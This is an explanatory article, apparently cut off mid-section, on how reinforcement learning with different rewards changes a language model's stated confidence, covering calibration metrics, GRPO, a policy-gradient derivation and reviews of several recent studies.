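# How reinforcement learning shapes a language model's stated confidence in its own answers

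## What stated confidence is and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model's stated confidence, which much of the literature calls verbalized confidence, is the probability of being correct that the model writes alongside its answer, such as "0.8" or "80%". The model produces this number as it does the rest of the response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Any training that changes what the model writes can therefore change the number too, even unintentionally. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, is now a common way to teach models to reason through problems. Depending on how responses are scored, it can push stated confidence far above the model's actual success rate or make the two match more closely.

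In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) print a typical response from their model to the question of who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The response has four marked parts. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would need to look the winner up. It then answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", wrote in a short analysis that this person is not a well-known figure in oceanography, and stated a confidence of 0.25.

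Two other versions of the same model also got the question wrong. The original version, before any reinforcement learning, named Lisa Levin with a confidence of 0.95. A version trained only to give correct answers named Laurence C. Smith with a confidence of 100 out of 100. That version had never learned to state a number, so the researchers added an unfinished sentence about its confidence to the end of the response and let the model complete it. Of the three stated confidences, only the 0.25 would have given a reader reason to check the answer.

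People and programs use a model's stated confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, check it or pass the question on. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such uses, selective prediction and model routing. In selective prediction, a system gives only the answers whose confidence clears a threshold. In model routing, it sends each question to a suitable model, for example a larger one when a small model is unsure. Confidence that is too high undermines both uses, and in fields such as medicine, law and finance it can mislead users about how far to rely on the system.

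### Token probability and agreement among samples

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, sort methods for estimating confidence into three classes: stated confidence, token probability and agreement among repeated samples.

Token probability comes from the model's internal workings. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an answer $a$ made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, written after some text $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

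$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model and $a_{<t}$ for the answer tokens already written. Long answers tend to score low on this product because they contain more factors. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore use the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power $1/L$. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a product of 0.65 and a geometric mean of 0.87.

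Both figures measure how likely the model is to write that exact string after that exact text, not how likely the answer is to be right. A model that is sure the answer is the United States may still split its probability between "USA" and "United States". The preceding text also affects the score. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five models and four question-answering datasets. The same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

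Agreement among samples, or self-consistency, requires running the model several times on one question. If the model gives $K$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and the most frequent one is $\hat a$, the confidence is the share of votes for $\hat a$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Eight matching answers out of ten give 0.8. In practice researchers usually count answers with the same meaning as matching, whatever their wording. A model with a fixed misconception will repeat it on every run and reach full agreement on a wrong answer.

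The three signals also differ in the number of runs and the access they require. According to the taxonomy in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence needs one run and only the response text. Agreement also needs only text, but takes one run per sample. Token probability takes one run but requires access to the probabilities, which an outside user may not have. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, uses stated confidence because it is easy to obtain and a system can act on it directly.

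One weakness of stated confidence is that it depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer gained 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering gains $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, so a model acting on its own confidence would answer whenever $p$ exceeds two thirds.

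Results from the formats barely agreed. The rank correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as one measurement. The whole number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet in 26.8% of those cases the model chose to pass when given the option. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, a figure for a model's stated confidence is best read together with the prompt and scale used to obtain it.

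### Calibration, discrimination and the usual metrics

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. For answer $i$, let $c_i$ be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let $z_i$ be the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Formally, stated confidence is perfectly calibrated if

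$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the model states. Of all the answers given with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and depends only on whether right answers tend to get the higher numbers.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups answers with similar confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

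$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in the bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average stated confidence. A lower ECE is better, and 0 is perfect. The choice of bins affects the result. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the ECE of an internal signal was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

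The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, averaged over all answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Discrimination alone has its own measure, AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones, it can be computed over all pairs of one right answer $i$ and one wrong answer $j$:

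$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j \,\text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr).$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer was given higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. The half point for ties matters because models so often state the same few numbers. The pairwise formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, so a model that always stated the same number would score 0 instead of the conventional 0.5.

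### A worked example with ten answers

If a model gives ten answers, six of them right, and states a confidence of 0.9 every time, all ten answers fall into one bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.30. Each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the Brier score is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

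If the model instead states 0.6 every time, its confidence matches its accuracy and the ECE is 0. The Brier score falls to $(6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.24$. All 24 pairs are still ties, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader identify the four wrong answers.

Two further cases help to show what each metric responds to. The ECE values assume ten bins of equal width.

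| Confidence stated for the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 for the six right, 0.95 for the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A model that states 0.8 for half of its answers and 0.4 for the other half, and is right at those rates, has the same ECE as a model that always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its Brier score and AUROC are better because it states higher confidence for the answers that are more likely to be right. If a model states 0.99 for each right answer and 0.95 for each of four wrong ones, its confidence ranks the answers perfectly, but a reader who took 0.95 at face value would accept all four wrong answers.

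A standard decomposition from weather forecasting, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, accounts for the Brier scores in the first three rows:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and here equals $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within the bins. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and is larger when stated confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Stating 0.9 throughout gives a reliability of 0.09 and a resolution of zero, for a score of 0.33. Stating 0.6 throughout makes both terms zero, so the score is 0.24. The mixture of 0.8 and 0.4 has a resolution of 0.04, which lowers the score to 0.20.

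Always stating the overall accuracy is therefore a useful baseline. *DirEAG* (2026), a study of confidence in mathematical answers, points out that this baseline has the lowest squared error of any constant confidence. Compared with it, the study's own method had a Brier score 0.021 to 0.086 lower in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and an AUROC 0.229 to 0.362 higher. Without such a comparison, a low calibration error may mean only that the model has learned its average success rate.

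### Low calibration error in measured data

Something close to the constant 0.6 occurs in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) measured the stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. On clean images nearly all the stated values fell into a single bin, and the model was usually right, so the number looked well calibrated. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49. A confidence signal taken from inside the same model reached 0.92, and on a plot of accuracy against confidence the two signals looked alike. When the researchers darkened the images severely, the ECE of stated confidence rose to 0.65. A nearly constant number can only be calibrated where the model's accuracy happens to match it. (The internal signal's ECE rose almost as much, to 0.61, so good discrimination on clean images did not protect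 its calibration.)

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version in text models. They tested the models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, and compared stated confidence, given as labels and converted to probabilities, with agreement among ten samples. With ten bins, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and the lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Assigning the overall accuracy to every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.20, so stated confidence did hold some information. Its ECE was low mainly because it stayed near the average, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task the calibrated value never went above 0.50.

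Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Given some answers with known outcomes, one can fit a curve that converts each stated number into the accuracy observed at that number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this for four models and cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The AUROC was 0.53–0.60 before the correction, and a curve that keeps the numbers in order cannot change it, because AUROC depends only on that order. Better discrimination requires the model itself to assign different numbers to right and wrong answers.

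The ranking of stated confidence against the other signals is unsettled, and seems to depend on the model and the method of measurement. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In mathematics, with two samples per question, stated confidence averaged over the samples had an AUROC of 0.73, and agreement between the samples had an AUROC of 0.71. With eight samples, the figures were 0.81 and 0.79. Averaging the two signals reached 0.84 with only two samples, so each evidently carries information that the other lacks. Kim and Kang found that changing the text before the answer could reverse the ranking of stated confidence and token probability in 8 of 20 settings, whether they judged by ECE or by AUROC.

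Reinforcement learning can lower a model's ECE without changing its stated confidence, because training usually makes the model more accurate. If a model always states 0.9 and its accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a positive calibration error, which applies the ECE formula only to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure isolates overconfidence, but it also shrinks as accuracy rises. A simple supplement is to compare the average stated confidence before and after training.

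### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a question, and each run draws one response, so its responses can vary. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a question, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the reward. Each update to the model's parameters then makes the tokens of high-reward responses more probable and those of low-reward responses less probable, so over many questions and updates the model shifts towards whatever earns reward.

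The update needs a standard for what counts as well rewarded. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which most of the research on training stated confidence now uses. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compares each response with its own group. The result is the advantage:

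$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes eight responses, two of which are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right response has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

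When all responses in a group earn the same reward, this formula gives each one an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that question, as *RePO* (2025) notes. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard for the model therefore teach it little. When the reward applies to the whole response, every token in it receives the same advantage. If a right answer ends with a stated confidence of 0.95, the update makes the digits of "0.95" more likely along with the steps of the solution.

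*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, since the deviation is small there. If one response out of eight is right instead of two, the advantage of a right response rises from 1.73 to 2.65. Damani and colleagues use only the difference from the group's mean, without the division, and suggest this may help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. They sample 32 responses per question.

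In one form of reinforcement learning, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward by checking the answer against a known solution or a set of tests. RLVR suits mathematics, programming and factual questions with short answers. It usually uses a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence the model stated.

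Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply is helpful. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Its score is used as the reward. Because that score is only an estimate, the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

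The choice between RLVR and RLHF is separate from the choice of algorithm. GRPO can take its reward from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, and DeepSeekMath used a reward model. The source of the reward makes a large difference to stated confidence. A correctness-only reward does not depend on the confidence the model states, while a reward model scores the whole response and may favour one level of confidence over another.

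## What happens to stated confidence when only correct answers are rewarded

By definition, a reward based only on correctness is the same for a right answer whether the model states a confidence of 0.3 or 0.99. Researchers nevertheless often report that training on such a reward makes models overconfident. Only experiments can establish that stated confidence rises, and if it does, the cause must be something other than a reward for stating higher confidence.

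### Why the reward is indifferent to the number

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a reward by two functions. A right answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E(c, p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

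For a correctness-only reward, $f(c) = 1$ and $g(c) = 0$, so the expected reward is $p$ for every value of $c$. Stating an honest confidence maximizes the expected reward, but so does stating any other number, so the reward has no bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

Tan and colleagues still place this reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum of schemes. Their reason is that a family of rewards that punish overconfidence less than underconfidence approaches the correctness-only reward as its members become more extreme. The placement describes the family and does not mean that the reward itself favours high numbers. (A correctness-only reward does encourage guessing, as they note with reference to Kalai and colleagues, but that concerns the choice of answer.)

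A model learns from parameter updates, so the updates need checking as well as the reward. The derivation below is the author's own and uses only the standard policy-gradient formula, which turns rewards into updates. Let $y$ be the reasoning and answer that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes for question $x$, and let $c$ be the confidence it writes afterwards. The probability of the whole response is

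$$\pi_\theta(y, c \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

With a reward $R(y)$ that depends only on the answer, the expected update has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\bigr].$$

The second part is the contribution of the confidence tokens. Once $y$ is fixed, $R(y)$ is a constant, and averaging over the numbers the model might state gives

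$$R(y)\sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y) = R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y) = R(y)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible numbers always add up to 1. The same argument covers GRPO, because each response's advantage depends only on which answers in the group are right, so it too is constant once the answers are fixed.

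For example, suppose that after a certain right answer a model states a confidence of 0.9 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3, and that the advantage is 1. The model computes these probabilities from an internal score for each option. When it states 0.9, the update raises the score of 0.9 in proportion to $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. When it states 0.6, the update lowers the score of 0.9 in proportion to 0.7. The increases are smaller but more frequent, so the average change is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$.

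This result holds only if the model states its confidence after its answer and the updates use fresh samples. If the model states "0.95" first, that number can influence its reasoning, and therefore its answer and the reward. Many algorithms reuse one batch of responses for several steps and limit how far each token's probability can move, which may leave a small effect on stated confidence.

### How the number can still move

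Only the contribution of the confidence tokens is zero. The same parameters produce the reasoning, the answer and the stated confidence, so an update that makes a correct solution more likely can also change the probability that the model states "0.9" after it. The reward would not reverse this side effect, and the derivation does not show whether it raises or lowers that probability.

Training also changes the text that comes before the stated confidence. Suppose a model states 0.9 after right answers and 0.7 after wrong ones, and training doesn't change this. If its accuracy rises from 40% to 63%, its average stated confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.83 only because it gives more right answers. That rise is legitimate, but a similar one could occur for a worse reason, for instance if training taught the model to write shorter solutions that mention fewer doubts.

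Sampling noise is another possible cause. The pushes in the example cancel on average, but a real update uses a limited number of responses, so the probability of each number drifts randomly. One number can therefore become dominant without earning more reward than the others. The drift slows as this happens. When the model states 0.9 with probability 0.99, nearly every sample contains 0.9 and pushes its score by only 0.01, while the alternatives hardly ever appear, so 0.9 can stay dominant for a long time. The number that was most common at the start is the most likely to become dominant. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested stated 90 or higher most of the time, so in similar models the dominant number would usually be high.

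Noise of this kind can affect stated confidence only if the model states a confidence during training, but a general loss of variety can affect it either way. If a model starts writing almost the same solution to a question every time, it will probably also write almost the same confidence number each time. Its stated confidence would then vary less, but this wouldn't determine whether it was high or low.

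### From one dominant response to a high number

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from reward maximisation itself. Let $\mathcal{Y}^+$ be the set of correct responses to a question. The model's expected reward is then the total probability of that set:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

According to the paper's Proposition 4.1, any optimal solution puts all of the probability on a single correct response unless training includes a term that rewards variety. The short proof treats the problem as a linear programme. The possible probability distributions form a shape whose corners are the distributions that put all of the probability on one response, and a linear function on such a shape reaches its maximum at a corner.

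A model can also reach maximum accuracy by varying its correct responses. If a question has two correct solutions and the model writes each half the time, its accuracy is 1, the same as if it always wrote the first. The longer proof in the paper's appendix shows that any distribution over correct responses is optimal. The argument therefore shows that a concentrated solution is among the best, not that it earns more reward than a varied one. Training may still narrow the range of responses, but the cause would be the training process rather than the reward.

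Even if training does concentrate probability on one response, that response could end in a stated confidence of 0.3 as easily as 0.99. Concentration makes the model state the same number more consistently, but it doesn't determine whether that number is high or low. The argument that concentration raises confidence works better for token probability, because a dominant response has a high probability by definition.

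Ma and colleagues extend the argument to new questions. A model's probabilities change smoothly as the question changes, but the correctness of a given response can change abruptly. The model may therefore still assign a high probability to a response on a similar question where that response is wrong. This plausibly explains why token probability misleads on unfamiliar material. Applying the explanation to stated confidence also requires assuming that a model more likely to write a response will state a higher number after it.

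Their own experiments allow a test of that assumption. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO with a correctness-only reward, and measured both signals before and after training. The table gives averages over five sets of competition and textbook problems. Positive calibration error counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
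|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The paper's main evidence that training worsens overconfidence is a rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. It reports these figures as results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but they match the five-test averages for confidence measured by token probability. For stated confidence, the same error fell from 0.426 to 0.363 on average across the five tests, and from 0.550 to 0.510 on the 2024 examination.

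The token-probability figures are also inconsistent with the printed definition of positive calibration error. Under that definition, the measure leaves out some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE. After training, however, it is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The calculation must differ from the definition, which makes the size of the reported rise hard to interpret.

In a second curve in the paper, average confidence rises from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its variance falls from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ma and colleagues do not say which signal the curve shows. ECE is always at least as large as the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE. After training, that sum is 0.95 for stated confidence and 0.85 for token probability over the five tests, and 0.92 and 0.80 on the 2024 examination. All of these are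 below 0.98, so the curve must use a different measure or a different set of responses. It may show the average probability per token, which would be high because most tokens in a long solution are nearly certain.

By the same bound, stated confidence was at most 0.90 before training and at most 0.95 after. It was probably close to those limits, because nearly all of the error was overconfidence. If stated confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by 11, that would explain why the calibration error fell. Accuracy also rose for two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, on all ten combinations of model and test, and ECE fell on nine.

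Stated confidence did become worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC fell on all five tests, to an average of 0.53 after training, which is close to chance. For a reader deciding which answers to check, that loss matters more than a small change in average confidence.

### Before and after training in one experiment

Damani and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness-only reward on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from the training questions, so that many were hard to answer. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six tasks it had not been trained on, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. In other runs, they trained on mathematics problems or started from OLMo-2-7B or Qwen3-8B.

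Each pair of figures in the table gives the values before and after training. The last column gives the upper bound on average stated confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE, capped at 1.

| Model and training data | Test | Accuracy | ECE | Upper bound on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Unfamiliar tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
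| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Unfamiliar tasks | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Unfamiliar tasks | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
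| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Unfamiliar tasks | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

The first two rows show that training cut the calibration error on HotpotQA and raised it on unfamiliar tasks. Both results fit a model that now states nearly 1.0 every time. If the stated confidence is always 1, ECE and the Brier score both equal the share of wrong answers, because each right answer contributes no error and each wrong one contributes an error of 1. On HotpotQA that share is $1 - 0.630 = 0.37$, and Damani and colleagues report 0.37 for both measures. On unfamiliar tasks it is $1 - 0.539 = 0.46$, and both measures are 0.46. The AUROC is 0.50 in each case, as it would be for a constant confidence.

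If average confidence started near its upper bound, it rose by about 0.07 on both HotpotQA and the unfamiliar tasks, and the opposite changes in ECE come from accuracy. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 0.23, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 0.16. The gap grew by 0.06 on the unfamiliar tasks because accuracy there rose by less than 0.01. The paper's histograms support this reading, since nearly all of the stated values on HotpotQA lay between 0.9 and 1.0 after training.

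However, average confidence was already very high before training. Qwen2.5-7B started with an AUROC of 0.54 on HotpotQA, so its stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Correctness-only training seems to have removed most of that slight ability. Training had little effect on Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 1.6 points and ECE by 0.02, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

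A difference in prompt format also confounds the comparison and may account for some of the 0.07 rise. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B received a prompt to analyse its confidence and state it between 0 and 1, while the trained version received only the unfinished sentence mentioned earlier, which called for a number between 0 and 100.

Another of the paper's tests suggests how large that effect could be. Damani and colleagues gave the trained model a longer prompt that told it to list its uncertainties before stating a number. On unfamiliar tasks, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.46 to 0.39, which erased the whole apparent increase over the untrained model's 0.40, while accuracy stayed about the same. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training may still have had an effect, because the untrained model never received the longer prompt and might have improved with it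 too.

Neither experiment tests the situation in the derivation. Damani and colleagues did not ask for confidence during correctness-only training, and Ma and colleagues trained on the original problems without a confidence prompt. The models wrote no confidence tokens during this training, so sampling noise in those tokens cannot have caused any change in stated confidence. The remaining possible causes are shared parameters, changes in the reasoning text and differences in how the researchers asked for confidence.

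### Reasoning models that express confidence better

Correctness-only training does not seem to always damage stated confidence. Reinforcement learning is central to how developers build reasoning models, yet Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that these models stated their confidence more accurately than ordinary ones. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families, on six sets of questions. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

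Higher accuracy does not explain the result. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. Its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen, used a wider range, though it seldom stated a confidence below 55%.

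These comparisons do not isolate reinforcement learning either, because the models in each pair differ in their training data and often in several stages of training. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating text from another model, DeepSeek R1, not through its own reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call slow thinking, in which a model considers alternatives, checks its work and changes course.

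Two of their experiments support that explanation. In one, they edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to keep only the steps leading directly to its final answer, then had the model state its confidence again. Its ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing only the passage in which the model explicitly assessed its confidence raised the ECE to just 0.063. The reasoning reduced to direct steps presented a one-sided case for the answer, so a model that bases its confidence on the text it has just written would be expected to state higher confidence.

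In the other experiment, ordinary models were given three examples of slow thinking and asked to reason the same way. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on trivia and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Its parameters did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the text before its stated confidence.

That finding could reconcile the two bodies of evidence. Correctness-only training shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning affects the stated confidence. Stated confidence may become more informative when training leads a model to explore alternatives, but may not when short, direct solutions earn just as much reward. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA averaged only 92 tokens per response on that dataset, including its reasoning, which leaves little room to consider alternatives. No experiment described so far has varied the style of reasoning during training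 while holding the reward fixed, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Deeper reasoning and second looks

Longer reasoning does not keep making a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. For Claude and o3-mini, the researchers also compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning.

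On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. If the models had kept stating the same, overly high confidence, ECE would have fallen by the full 10.8 points, so their average confidence probably rose by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more.

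The clearest result comes from questions that a model answered wrongly at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. Moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised that confidence by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, even though the answers were still wrong.

This conflicts less with Yoon and colleagues' findings than it may seem. They found that calibration improved between the start of a model's reasoning and its natural end, but did not reliably improve further when they forced the model to continue. Considering alternatives may improve calibration at first, but with more time the model may mostly collect support for the answer it has settled on.

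Asking models to reassess their confidence had mixed results. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the reasoning from the first attempt and asked how confident it was in the original answer. A neutral request slightly worsened calibration on average. Asking the model to look for flaws helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with a stated confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled. Whoever runs a model chooses how much it reasons and whether it reassesses its confidence, so none of these differences measures an effect of training.

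### What calibration scores for released models can tell

Public benchmarks also report calibration errors for the strongest released models. One such benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. These scores help readers judge how far to trust a particular model's stated confidence, but they provide little evidence of how reinforcement learning affected that confidence.

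Calibration error falls when an overconfident model gets more answers right, so a newer model can score better on calibration than its predecessor without changing its stated confidence. Mei and colleagues found signs of this pattern across their five sets of questions. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −1, as it would be if the model always stated the same, overly high confidence. The correlation was weaker for Claude, at −0.69, so its stated confidence evidently varied with the difficulty of the questions to some extent.

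The other problem is that outsiders usually lack a suitable comparison. A released model has usually gone through imitation of written examples, RLHF and RLVR, and its developer may also have trained it on confidence. Outsiders seldom have access to the version from just before one of these stages. To isolate the effect of a correctness-only reward, a developer would have to test the model before and after the stage that uses it, with the same prompt and questions, and report average stated confidence and AUROC as well as calibration error.

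## Rewards that rise with stated confidence

A correctness-only reward is indifferent to stated confidence. Some other rewards pay more for a higher number whether the answer is right or wrong, and so push the number up directly. If the rewards $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one both increase with $c$, the expected reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = p\,f'(c) + (1-p)\,g'(c).$$

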